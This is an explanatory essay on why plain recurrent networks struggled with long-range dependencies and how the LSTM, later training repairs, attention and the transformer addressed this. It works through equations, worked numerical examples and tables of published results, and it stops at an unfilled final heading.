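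## Why recurrent networks lost information and what the LSTM changed

By the early 1990s, researchers knew that recurrent networks did badly when a prediction depended on something many steps back. The state might have been unable to hold information for that long, or training might have failed to find the weights that would make it do so. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation, and therefore the view that the LSTM removed an obstacle rather than added a capability. However, the repairs that let older networks catch up had the same aim as the LSTM.

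### How the training signal shrinks or grows

At step *t*, a plain recurrent network computes its new state *h<sub>t</sub>* from the previous state and the current input *x<sub>t</sub>*:

*h<sub>t</sub>* = tanh(*W h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *U x<sub>t</sub>* + *b*)

*W* and *U* are tables of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and tanh is a fixed curve that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Putting the equation into itself "unrolls" the network. After two steps, for example:

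*h*<sub>2</sub> = tanh(*W* tanh(*W h*<sub>0</sub> + *U x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*) + *U x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*)

A recurrent network applies the same weights at each word, so a thirteen-word sentence unrolls into a network thirteen layers deep. Backpropagation through time is ordinary backpropagation applied to this unrolled network.

Suppose the network makes a bad prediction at step *t*, and training has to work out how much the state at an earlier step *k* contributed. A small change in *h<sub>k</sub>* alters the next state, which alters the one after it, and so on up to *h<sub>t</sub>*. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect over the whole stretch is the product of the effects of the single steps:

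∂*h<sub>t</sub>* / ∂*h<sub>k</sub>* = *J<sub>t</sub>* × *J*<sub>*t*−1</sub> × … × *J*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, where *J<sub>i</sub>* = *D<sub>i</sub> W*

Each *J<sub>i</sub>* is a Jacobian, a table of slopes for how much each number in one state changes with each number in the state before. *D<sub>i</sub>* holds the slopes of the tanh curve at step *i*. The slope is 1 when a unit's output is 0 and falls towards 0 as the output approaches −1 or 1.

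In a network with a single unit, each Jacobian is a single number. If that number is 0.9 at every step, only 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.00003, of the signal is left after 100 steps. If it is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold. These are called vanishing and exploding gradients. For larger networks, *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that the long-range signal must vanish if the largest factor by which *W* can stretch any list of numbers, multiplied by the steepest slope of the curve, is less than 1. The signal can explode only if that product is greater than 1, and even then it may not.

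The network uses the same weight at every step, so the gradient for that weight is a sum with one term for each earlier step. When the distant terms vanish, only the recent ones remain, so nearby words dominate what the network learns. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, doesn't help because it multiplies near and distant terms alike. The failure is also hard to diagnose because, as *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out, a gradient near zero could mean either that the network has poor weights or that the late output really doesn't depend on the early input.

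Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. His supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, told Serious Science that he likes to call it the "fundamental deep learning problem". Hochreiter traced the error from unit to unit along every possible route through the unrolled network. Each step multiplies the error by a weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. Networks of the time commonly used the logistic function, whose slope is never more than one quarter, so any weight smaller than 4 shrinks the error. For example, a unit with a weight of 2 on its connection to itself passes back at most half the error at each step.

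Starting with larger weights generally does not solve the problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explain in their summary of the thesis that large weights push units towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

### Why stable storage makes gradients vanish

Hochreiter's analysis leaves open whether a different setting of the weights could both store information and pass the training signal back. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994), Bengio, Simard and Frasconi argued that no setting could do both for an important class of networks. They wanted a network to store information for any length of time, ignore irrelevant inputs in the meantime, and learn to do this in a reasonable time. They found that the first two requirements conflict with the third.

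A single tanh unit with a connection to itself shows the conflict. If the weight on that connection is greater than 1, the unit has two resting values, one positive and one negative. A strong input pushes it to one of them, and it stays there despite small random inputs, so it can store one bit.

With a weight of 1.25, the resting values are about 0.71 and −0.71. Near either of them, each step multiplies any small disturbance by about 0.62, so noise dies away. The training signal shrinks at the same rate, because backpropagation computes the effect of a small early change on a later state. After 20 steps, less than one ten-thousandth of that effect remains. Making the unit more resistant to noise therefore makes the training signal vanish faster. A weight of 2, for example, stores the bit more securely, with resting values near 0.96 and −0.96, but each step leaves only 0.17 of a disturbance.

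Bengio and colleagues proved a general version. If a network keeps its state near a stable resting point or cycle, the influence of the early state on later ones goes to zero over time. Outside the region where disturbances shrink, small errors can grow until the network holds the wrong memory.

They also trained the single unit. Training could adjust the first three inputs, which were followed by random noise, and the unit had to end near 0.8 for one class of sequence and near −0.8 for the other. With sequences of 20 steps, training seldom succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial weight was small. In another test they started from a weight of 1.25, which already let the unit hold a bit, so training only had to find suitable inputs. Even this became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer. In this example the plain network had the capacity to store the information, but gradient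 descent could not reliably learn to use it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the proof has limits. It covers stable resting points and cycles but leaves open what happens in chaotic networks. It shows that gradient descent becomes less efficient as gaps get longer, not that learning is impossible. In their experiments, simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse setting to escape a dead end, did well on all three test problems but took at least ten times as much training as the other methods. Training on short sequences first also helped on some tasks, because the network quickly settled into a suitable region of weights.

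Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* supports the same diagnosis. It reports that guessing weights at random solved several test problems faster than the earlier algorithms those problems had been used to promote. The problems were therefore too easy to be good tests of a learning method. The result also means that, at least on these simple tasks, suitable weights were common enough to find by chance, yet gradient descent kept failing to find them.

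### The memory cell and its gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber began their design by working out how to keep the error signal constant through one unit connected to itself. The slope of the unit's activation function times its weight must equal 1 at every value, so the function must be a straight line. The simplest choice is a weight of 1 and a function that outputs its input unchanged. The unit then keeps its old value and adds whatever comes in. They called this the constant error carousel.

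On its own, the carousel is hard to train. The same incoming weight has to let in "Maria" and then block "boys" and "station", so training pushes it in opposite directions. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict, because it must pass on the stored value when the prediction depends on it and block it at other times. Gates resolve both conflicts by letting the effective strength of each connection vary from step to step.

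For a single memory cell, in the notation now common, the calculation at each step is:

- Input gate: *i<sub>t</sub>* = σ(*W<sub>i</sub> x<sub>t</sub>* + *R<sub>i</sub> h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b<sub>i</sub>*)
- Candidate value: *z<sub>t</sub>* = tanh(*W<sub>z</sub> x<sub>t</sub>* + *R<sub>z</sub> h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b<sub>z</sub>*)
- Cell: *c<sub>t</sub>* = *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *i<sub>t</sub>* × *z<sub>t</sub>*
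- Output gate: *o<sub>t</sub>* = σ(*W<sub>o</sub> x<sub>t</sub>* + *R<sub>o</sub> h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b<sub>o</sub>*)
- Output: *h<sub>t</sub>* = *o<sub>t</sub>* × tanh(*c<sub>t</sub>*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> holds the previous outputs of all the cells. The 1997 paper used rescaled logistic functions instead of tanh, but this doesn't affect the argument.

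Suppose the cell starts at 0. At "Maria" the input gate is 0.95 and the candidate value is 0.9, so the cell rises to 0.855. At "boys" the candidate value is −0.8, but the input gate is only 0.01, so the cell drops by 0.008. If the output gate is 0.9 when the network reaches "by", the cell outputs about 0.62.

The important change is in the third line, where the LSTM carries over the old cell value and adds to it. A plain network instead multiplies its whole state by *W* and squashes the result at every step. Along the LSTM's path, the slope from one cell value to the next is exactly 1, so multiplying the slopes over 100 steps still gives 1. The signal can change size as it enters or leaves the cell, but that change doesn't depend on how long the cell held the value.

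Error can also leave a cell by indirect paths, because the gates depend on earlier outputs, which depend on earlier cell values. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's training rule cut off this error, and they showed that the signal stays constant only under that rule. In a few experiments with the full gradient, they saw no significant difference, because the error outside the cells vanished quickly.

The 1994 proof does not apply to the LSTM because the LSTM's cell has no stable resting value. Nothing pulls the cell back after a disturbance, so any noise that enters it remains. The input gate therefore has to keep noise out, whereas Bengio's single unit could damp it. The cell's value can also drift if most of its inputs have the same sign, eventually reaching a point where the output curve is nearly flat and the gradient vanishes. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reduced the early drift by starting training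 with the input gates nearly closed.

Their cell also had no way to erase its contents, which is a problem in a long stream of text with no marked place to start afresh. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in *Learning to Forget* (2000). It changes the third line to:

*c<sub>t</sub>* = *f<sub>t</sub>* × *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *i<sub>t</sub>* × *z<sub>t</sub>*

The forget gate *f<sub>t</sub>* clears the cell when it is 0 and keeps the cell's full contents when it is 1, as in the 1997 design. Gradients can vanish again because they are now multiplied by *f<sub>t</sub>* at each step along the cell. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 0.37 of the signal survives 100 steps, but at 0.9 only about 0.00003 does. Unlike the factor in a plain network, the gate can change with the input, so a network can learn to hold a value through one sentence and drop it at the start of the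 next.

The starting value of the gate matters for the same reason. If its constant *b<sub>f</sub>* starts at 0 and its other inputs are small, the gate begins half open and the signal halves at every step. If the constant starts at 4, the signal keeps about 98% of its size at each step. Le, Jaitly and Hinton tried starting constants from 1 to 20 for their LSTMs in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (2015). On one memory task, the best constant was 1 for sequences of 150 steps and 10 for sequences of 400.

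### The 1997 experiments

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the LSTM on six groups of artificial tasks, using networks with 93 to 10,504 weights. They compared it with systems including Elman's network and plain recurrent networks trained by backpropagation through time or by real-time recurrent learning, which computes the gradient as the network reads the sequence. They also compared it with Schmidhuber's neural sequence chunker, a pair of networks that compresses the predictable parts of a sequence.

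| Task | Shortest gap | LSTM | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict strings from a small artificial grammar | 9 steps | 97 to 100% of runs succeeded | Elman's network 0%, recurrent cascade-correlation 50%, real-time recurrent learning "some fraction" |
| Recall the first symbol after a fixed series | 100 steps | 100% | Both plain networks 0%, chunker 33% |
| The same, with random symbols in between | 100 steps | 100% | All three failed |
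| Recall one symbol among random distractors, with an unpredictable end | 1,000 steps | Solved after 49,000 to 203,000 training sequences | Not run |
| Add two marked numbers | 500 steps | About 1 error in 2,560 tests | Not run |
| Multiply two marked numbers | 50 steps | About 14 errors in 2,560 tests | Not run |
| Report the order of two or three distant symbols | 40 or 24 steps | 1 or 2 errors in 2,560 tests | Not run |

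The second task gives the closest comparison. The network sees one of two nearly identical sequences and has to predict the last symbol, which matches the first. Both designs had the same layout, except that the LSTM had a memory cell and an input gate in place of the plain network's one hidden unit, which gave it 10,504 weights instead of 10,404. Plain networks trained with real-time recurrent learning succeeded in up to 78 percent of runs with a gap of four steps and in none with a gap of ten. With a gap of 100 steps, plain networks failed even after five million training sequences, while the LSTM needed about 5,000. The comparison isn't exact, because the memory cell joined the network only after the error had stopped falling, but it is hard to attribute such a difference to 100 extra weights.

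Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left the plain networks out of the later tasks because they had already failed at ten steps. It was reasonable to expect them to fail again, but this leaves no measured result for plain networks to compare with the LSTM's often-quoted figure of 1,000 steps. The task behind that figure also required the network to remember only one bit, which of two symbols had appeared, although it had to pick that symbol out from a great deal of noise.

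The paper also reports that the LSTM could not learn whether a string of 500 bits contained an odd or even number of ones, a task that random guessing of weights solves quickly. Its efficient training rule also could not easily learn to compare two distant inputs when storing only one of them does not reduce the error. In that case, the gradient does not show that storing one input is a step toward the solution, even if it is preserved over the long gap.

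The experiments show that changing the architecture made it possible to learn some tasks that the common methods of 1997 could not, but not whether a plain recurrent network could have learned them with a better training method.

### Plain networks, repaired

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any computer, however much memory the computer uses. Expressive power was therefore not the obstacle, at least in theory.

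In the proof, the network stores an unlimited memory in the digits of a single number. A unit can hold a stack of bits as a fraction in base 4, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. To add a bit on top, the network divides the number by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4. To remove it, the network reverses the operation. Two such stacks can replace the unlimited tape in Alan Turing's model of a computer.

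Each stored bit takes two more binary digits, however, so the proof needs numbers of unlimited precision. A standard 32-bit number has about 24 binary digits of precision, enough for a stack of about twelve bits. The theorem rules out the strong claim that recurrence itself puts some computable tasks out of reach, but it gives little guidance about real networks and doesn't show how training could find the weights. Bengio's single unit is better evidence about real networks because it holds its one bit on ordinary hardware.

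Exploding gradients proved easy to fix. With an exploding gradient, a single update can move the weights far from the region where they were improving. Pascanu and colleagues used gradient clipping, a version of a method that one of them, Tomas Mikolov, had used earlier. When the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, clipping shrinks it to that threshold without changing its direction. *FlashRNN* (2024) presents a library for running traditional recurrent networks on modern chips. The library still clips the gradient at each step, and the paper describes the lack of a guarantee against explosion as rarely a problem in practice.

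Clipping can't restore a vanished signal, so Pascanu and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. For each step backwards, it divides the signal's length after the step by its length before, subtracts 1 and squares the result. A step that shrinks the signal to 0.9 of its length adds a penalty of 0.01. Training then favours weights that keep the signal's length about the same, without any change to the architecture.

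They tested this on a version of the 1997 task about the order of two distant symbols. On sequences longer than 20 steps, gradient descent failed with or without clipping. With both clipping and the penalty, it succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps, and the trained network also handled sequences up to twice as long as those in training. The same method solved the addition and multiplication tasks at lengths of up to 200, but only one run in eight succeeded on a random permutation task. James Martens and Sutskever had worked on sequences of the same length in 2011 with the more elaborate training method that Sutskever mentions in his interview.

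These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the LSTM's memory cell was necessary. A plain network that failed beyond 20 steps could reach 200 when only its training changed. Nobody in that work took the plain network to 1,000 steps, so the two designs may still have differed over the longest gaps.

The penalty made less difference on ordinary text. When the networks predicted the next character in a standard collection of news text, clipping reduced the average error on unseen text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character, and the penalty reduced it only slightly further, to 1.41. Most of what determines the next character lies close by, so better long-range memory can help only a little. When the networks predicted the fifth character ahead, where Pascanu and colleagues expected distant information to matter more, the penalty reduced the error from 3.89 to 3.74 bits.

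Le, Jaitly and Hinton found a simpler fix. They replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and started *W* as the identity matrix, which copies the old state. Without input, such a network keeps its state, and the training signal passes back at full size as long as the units stay positive. Le and colleagues note that an LSTM behaves the same way when its forget gates are fully open.

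They compared this network with LSTMs and with tanh networks on four tasks:

| Task and measure (lower is better) | Tanh network | Identity start | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two marked numbers, sequences of 200 to 400 steps | No setting worked | Learned about as well as the LSTM | Learned, with difficulty at 400 |
| Recognising a handwritten digit from 784 pixels, one at a time (error) | Failed | 3% | 34% |
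| Predicting the next word in a billion-word collection (perplexity) | 71.8 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| Recognising speech sounds, five layers, reading in both directions (error) | 34.8% | 29.7% | 29.1% |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among. On the language task, better initial weights and a different activation function closed about four-fifths of the gap between the tanh network and the LSTM, when the networks had roughly equal numbers of weights. This fits well with the view that the LSTM removed a bottleneck rather than added a capability.

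The LSTM did worse on the digits, but Le and colleagues warn that they tuned their LSTMs little and that better settings might change the ranking. The repaired network was also sensitive to its settings. The learning rate that worked for it on the digits was 10<sup>−8</sup>, a million times smaller than the LSTM's. For speech, starting from the full identity matrix made training slow and sometimes unstable, apparently because the network kept accumulating old sound that it should have dropped. Le and colleagues had to start from one hundredth of the identity instead. They had to choose the starting point to suit the task, whereas an LSTM can adjust how much it forgets at each step.

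Talathi and Vartak (2015), in *Improving performance of recurrent neural network with relu nonlinearity*, changed the starting weights again and reported comparable or better results on the adding and digit tasks. In 2023, Antonio Orvieto and colleagues, in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, moved the nonlinear functions out of the recurrent update and placed them between the layers. Each part of the state was then multiplied by its own learned number at every step. The researchers started these numbers at a size just below 1 and kept them from exceeding 1. The resulting model matched the best of a newer family of recurrent models on a standard set of long-sequence tests and helped lead to today's linear recurrent models.

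Not all of the successful repairs relied on something like a protected memory. Pascanu's penalty did not, since it left the network's design unchanged. The identity start is a borderline case, because it has no gates but the state already keeps its contents before training begins. Orvieto's version builds that tendency into the architecture. All of these methods are meant to keep the factor per step close to 1, whether through the design, the starting weights or the training objective. The LSTM was the first widely successful way to do this, and a reliable one, but not the only one. The comparison by Collins and colleagues also suggests this.

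This result supports the obstacle view, but most of the successful repairs came fourteen or more years after the LSTM appeared in 1997. For much of that period, a researcher who needed to bridge a gap of 100 steps could do it with an LSTM but had few practical ways to do it with a plain network. The LSTM therefore did add a capability in practice for a time, although later training methods removed much of its advantage.

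### How much context a trained LSTM used

Once gradients could persist across long gaps, LSTM language models could in principle use all the preceding text. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much of it one model used. They trained an LSTM that was strong for its time on two collections, about 0.9 million tokens of *Wall Street Journal* articles and 2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia. With the weights fixed, they then altered the earlier text at test time by cutting it short, shuffling it, or removing and replacing words. If a change did not affect the loss, the model had not been using the information that the change removed.

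The model used about 200 tokens of context on average. With only the last 150 tokens of a news article, or 250 of a Wikipedia article, its perplexity was within about 1 percent of its perplexity with all the preceding text. For common words, only the last 50 tokens mattered, and for words such as "the" the last 10 were enough. Rare words benefited from more than 200.

Within that range the model used distant text coarsely. Shuffling the words in a 20-token window made predictions much worse if the window was the most recent one, but barely affected them if it lay further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing those words with random ones raised the loss, so the model still retained some information about which words had appeared, though not about their order. Khandelwal and colleagues describe this as a rough sense of the topic. "Maria", twelve words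 before the prediction, is well within the range where order matters. If the name had come two paragraphs earlier, the model might have retained only that the text was about a family.

This is consistent with the 1997 experiment in which an LSTM retained information over 1,000 steps. The network had to keep one bit, and every training sequence trained it to keep the same kind of bit. In ordinary text, any of several hundred words might matter later, and an LSTM has to fit what it keeps into a fixed-size state before it has processed the text that determines which ones do.

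The text collections were small, and a model trained on more text might have learned to use more of its context. Khandelwal and colleagues varied the size of the model, how many steps back the training signal travelled, and dropout, a method of discouraging memorisation. These changes affected the loss but not how it depended on context. They also point out that the model was never trained on shuffled or shortened text, so the tests, if anything, overstate how much it relied on the information they removed.

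Their last experiments suggest that the LSTM has a 200-token limit even though more distant text contains useful information. They looked at words that had already appeared in the text and tested whether the LSTM used the earlier occurrence. When it was within the last 50 tokens, deleting just that word harmed predictions more than deleting all the text further back. When the only occurrence was further back, deleting just that word did less harm than deleting all the distant text, so the model was using the distant text as a whole and making little use of the particular word.

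Khandelwal and colleagues then added a neural cache, a separate store that records each word along with the LSTM's state at that point. When the current state resembles a recorded one, the cache raises the probability of the word stored with it. The cache helped most with words that the model could copy only from the distant text. That text contained useful information, and the LSTM could use it once it could look up individual earlier words.

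## What attention and the transformer changed

The neural cache helped an LSTM because it let the network look up individual earlier words. Attention builds a similar lookup into the network and trains it with the rest of it. Recurrent translation systems had attention first. The transformer then dropped recurrence, which also made training faster on graphics chips. Better access to earlier words and faster training are separate gains, but most comparisons from the period mix them.

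### One vector for a whole sentence

In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated English into French with two LSTMs. The first read the English sentence, and its final state was a vector of 8,000 numbers. The second started from that vector and wrote the French one word at a time. The vector was its only information about the English sentence, and it was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

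Researchers usually score translation systems with BLEU, which counts how many of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in a human translation. If the human wrote "Maria walked home by herself" and the system produced "Maria went home by herself", four of the five words match, two of the four pairs and one of the three triples, so the score drops even though "went" is a fair translation. BLEU pools these counts over a whole test set, averages the shares that match and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100. Post (2018) found in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that common choices about how to split and tidy the text can move a score by as much as 1.8 points, so small differences between papers mean little.

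Sutskever and colleagues gained much more than that by feeding in the English backwards. BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6, and perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7. To see why this might help, suppose both sentences have ten words in matching order. When the English is read forwards, every word comes ten steps before its French counterpart. When it is reversed, the first pair is one step apart, the second is three steps apart and the last is nineteen. The average is still ten, but training now has some short gaps to start from. Sutskever and colleagues offered this explanation but said it was incomplete. The network had the same weights to train and the same 8,000 numbers in both cases, so a lack of room in the vector can't explain the lower score with forward English. The problem was that training hadn't made good use of that room, much as it hadn't worked well for plain recurrent networks over long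 gaps.

They were surprised that the reversed system also did well on long sentences, because other groups had found the opposite. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) tested a smaller network with 1,000 gated units, which are simpler than LSTM cells. It scored 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.9 on the whole test set. A phrase-based system, an older kind that assembles translations from stored fragments, had no such trouble with length, scoring 32.0 and 33.3. The network's French translation of one long sentence about a state's rules for keeping marijuana businesses away from schools was about balancing children's rights within the limits of a blood-collection company.

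Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that the vector lacked the capacity for a long, complicated sentence. That is plausible, but they had trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words, so it also had no practice with longer ones. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) mentions both problems. Its workaround, cutting a long sentence into clauses and translating each one separately, improved the results.

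### Attention in a recurrent translator

Bahdanau and colleagues kept the recurrence but got rid of the single vector. In their system, two recurrent networks read the English sentence, one forwards and one backwards. At each word, their combined states form a list of 2,000 numbers that describes the word and its surroundings, and the system keeps every list. The decoder, which writes the French, is also recurrent. Before it writes each word, a small extra network scores every English word against the decoder's current state. The decoder then receives an average of the lists, weighted by those scores. It can draw on 60,000 numbers for a thirty-word sentence and twice as many for a sixty-word sentence.

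They trained systems with and without attention on the same data:

| Longest sentence in training | BLEU without attention | BLEU with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| 50 words | 17.8 | 26.8 |
| 50 words, with much longer training | Not run | 28.5 |

The attention system trained only on short sentences beat the plain system trained on longer ones. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted BLEU against sentence length and found that the plain systems' scores fell steeply as sentences got longer. The scores of the attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words did not decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one example, an English sentence says that a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The plain system translated the first part correctly but ended with French that means "based on his state of health", while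 the attention system translated the whole sentence correctly.

The two systems in the second row of the table each trained for about 110 hours on the same model of graphics chip, so hardware doesn't explain the difference in their scores. The attention system scored nine points higher even though it completed only 288,000 updates in that time, compared with 600,000 for the plain one. Attention may not account for all nine points, though, because that system also had the second, backward-reading network and some extra weights.

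The 28.5 is lower than the 30.6 that Sutskever and colleagues got on the same test set without attention. Their network was much larger, with 384 million weights, and it could write 80,000 different French words, against 30,000 for the attention system, so the comparison is weak evidence about attention by itself. But it suggests that a recurrent translator with a bigger vector and a training trick could perform well without attention, at least on sentences, which favours the view that attention removed a bottleneck.

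Later tests gave mixed results on how well attention handled long sentences. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), translation quality again held up as sentences got longer. In *Cseq2seq* (2016), attention-based systems lost about 8 BLEU points on sentences of more than 50 words. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) credits attention with fixing the problem only "somewhat". In its English-to-Spanish tests, a phrase-based system did better on sentences of 60 or more tokens, and the neural system's translations of sentences over 80 tokens were much too short.

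*Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) offers a reason for the short output. An attention-based translator can access any source word, but it keeps no explicit record of which words it has translated, so it may leave out a whole clause and stop early. Adding such a record produced longer and better translations. The translator therefore needed a way to track its progress as well as access to the source.

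### How a transformer layer works

The 2017 translation model by Vaswani and colleagues has a six-layer encoder for the source sentence and a six-layer decoder for the translation. Each token starts as a list of 512 numbers, learned in training along with the other weights. Attention by itself ignores word order, so shuffling the earlier words would not change their scores at a given position or the resulting blend.

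To supply the order, the network adds a second list of 512 numbers that depends only on the token's position. Half of them are sines and half are cosines:

sin(*pos* / 10000<sup>2*i*/512</sup>) and cos(*pos* / 10000<sup>2*i*/512</sup>)

Here *pos* is the position and *i* picks out a pair of numbers in the list. Some of the waves repeat about every six positions and others only after tens of thousands. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this pattern would make relative distances easy to learn and would carry over to texts longer than those in training. They also tried learned position numbers, which scored about the same (25.7 BLEU against 25.8).

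Each layer then multiplies a token's list by three tables of weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how relevant the second token is to the first. The value is what a token contributes to the blend. For all positions at once, the calculation is:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d<sub>k</sub>*) *V*

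*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each token. *QK*<sup>T</sup> contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. *d<sub>k</sub>* is how many numbers each key has. For each query, softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the shares add up to one.

This example uses three tokens from the earlier sentence, "Maria", "boys" and "by", and gives each a query, a key and a value of two numbers. The query at "by" is (2, 1).

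| Token | Key | Query times key | Divided by √2 | *e* to that power | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (2, 1) | 5 | 3.54 | 34.3 | 0.92 | (2, 0) |
| boys | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.05 | (−1, 3) |
| by | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | (0, 1) |

The output at "by" is 0.92 × (2, 0) + 0.05 × (−1, 3) + 0.03 × (0, 1), or about (1.8, 0.2), which is close to the value for "Maria". If a large first number favours "herself", later layers can now predict that word. In a real model, training sets these numbers, and they rarely have such neat meanings.

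Dividing by √*d<sub>k</sub>* keeps training stable. If the numbers in a query and a key vary independently with a typical size of 1, a dot product over 64 of them has a typical size of 8. Two scores 8 apart would give one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other, and the softmax curve is nearly flat there, so almost no training signal gets through. Dividing by √64, or 8, puts the scores 1 apart and reduces the ratio to 2.7.

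The match between "by" and "Maria" does not weaken with distance, but "Maria" gets a smaller share of the attention when there are more tokens in the text. If 500 more tokens stood between them, each with a score of 0, that share would drop from 0.92 to 0.06. Training can compensate by making the match stronger. Increasing the scaled score from the example's 3.54 to 10 would bring the share to 0.98. So the route between the two words stays short in a long text, but picking out the right word gets harder.

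If the next word depends on both the subject's gender and a recent verb, averaging them into a single blend can also lose both pieces of information. The transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with 64 numbers each, joined the eight outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another table of weights. With total computation held constant, one head scored 24.9 BLEU on their development set, eight scored 25.8 and 32 scored 25.4.

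After attention, a small network processes each position by itself. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the list back to 512. Both stages add their output to their input instead of replacing it:

new list = normalise(*x* + stage(*x*))

This is called a residual path, and it helps the training signal travel across layers in roughly the way the LSTM's cell helps it travel across time. Because the old list is carried forward by addition, the signal can travel back without passing through the multiplications inside each stage. The LSTM's additive route runs from word to word and gets longer with the text, while the transformer's runs from layer to layer and stays the same length however long the text is.

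Each decoder layer has one more attention stage, where the queries come from the translation and the keys and values come from the source sentence. This stage applies Bahdanau's idea within the transformer. When the decoder attends to its own earlier words, the network sets the scores of all later words to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero.

### Recurrence and attention on three counts

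Vaswani and colleagues compared the kinds of layer for a sequence of *n* tokens, with *d* numbers for each token:

| | Recurrent layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the two most distant tokens | Grows with *n* | Fixed |
| Operations that must run one after another | Grows with *n* | Fixed |
| Total cost | *n* × *d*<sup>2</sup> | *n*<sup>2</sup> × *d* |

The first row concerns a learning problem in which the training signal can vanish over many steps. With attention, the signal from "herself" reaches "Maria" in one step within a layer.

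The second row concerns speed. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer in training can work on all the positions in a text at once, because the correct text is already available and the mask stops each position from using later words. This advantage mostly disappears when the model writes text, since it has to produce each token before it can predict the next. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential as a goal for later research.

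Attention does worse than recurrence on the third row once the text is long enough. With *d* = 512 and a sentence of 50 tokens, the formulas give about 13 million operations for a recurrent layer and 1.3 million for attention. The two are equal at 512 tokens. At 10,000 tokens the recurrent layer needs 2.6 billion and attention 51 billion. The formulas omit constant factors, and the one for attention also omits the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, which take about *n* × *d*<sup>2</sup> operations. The transformer's saving on short sentences is therefore smaller than these figures suggest. On long texts it does need more operations, because it keeps every earlier token available.

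### The 2017 scores and what they cost

Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer against the best published translators, including a recurrent system from Google built from LSTMs with attention.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training operations | English–French BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent translator | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
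| Several of these combined | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

For German, the base transformer beat Google's single system by 2.7 points with about a seventh of the operations. For French, where there was about eight times as much training data, the base model fell short and the big one won with about a sixth of the operations. (Elsewhere in the paper the big model's French score is 41.0.)

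Vaswani and colleagues estimated these operation counts by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and a typical speed for that kind of chip. The big transformer, for example, ran for 3.5 days on eight chips rated at 9.5 trillion operations a second, which comes to 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The speed depends on the chip and not the architecture, so any time a recurrent network left a chip idle, waiting for the previous step, would count as operations too. The table therefore measures chip time, and doesn't separate how much of the transformer's advantage came from needing less arithmetic and how much from keeping the chips busier.

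One smaller experiment suggests a gain other than speed. Vaswani and colleagues trained a transformer to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, using only about 40,000 examples. It scored 91.3, compared with 88.3 for an earlier general-purpose recurrent network. With so little data, computing time was hardly the limit, so the transformer seems to have learned more from the same examples. But the best system in the comparison, at 93.3, was a recurrent network with grammar built into its design.

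### Did the hardware pick the winner?

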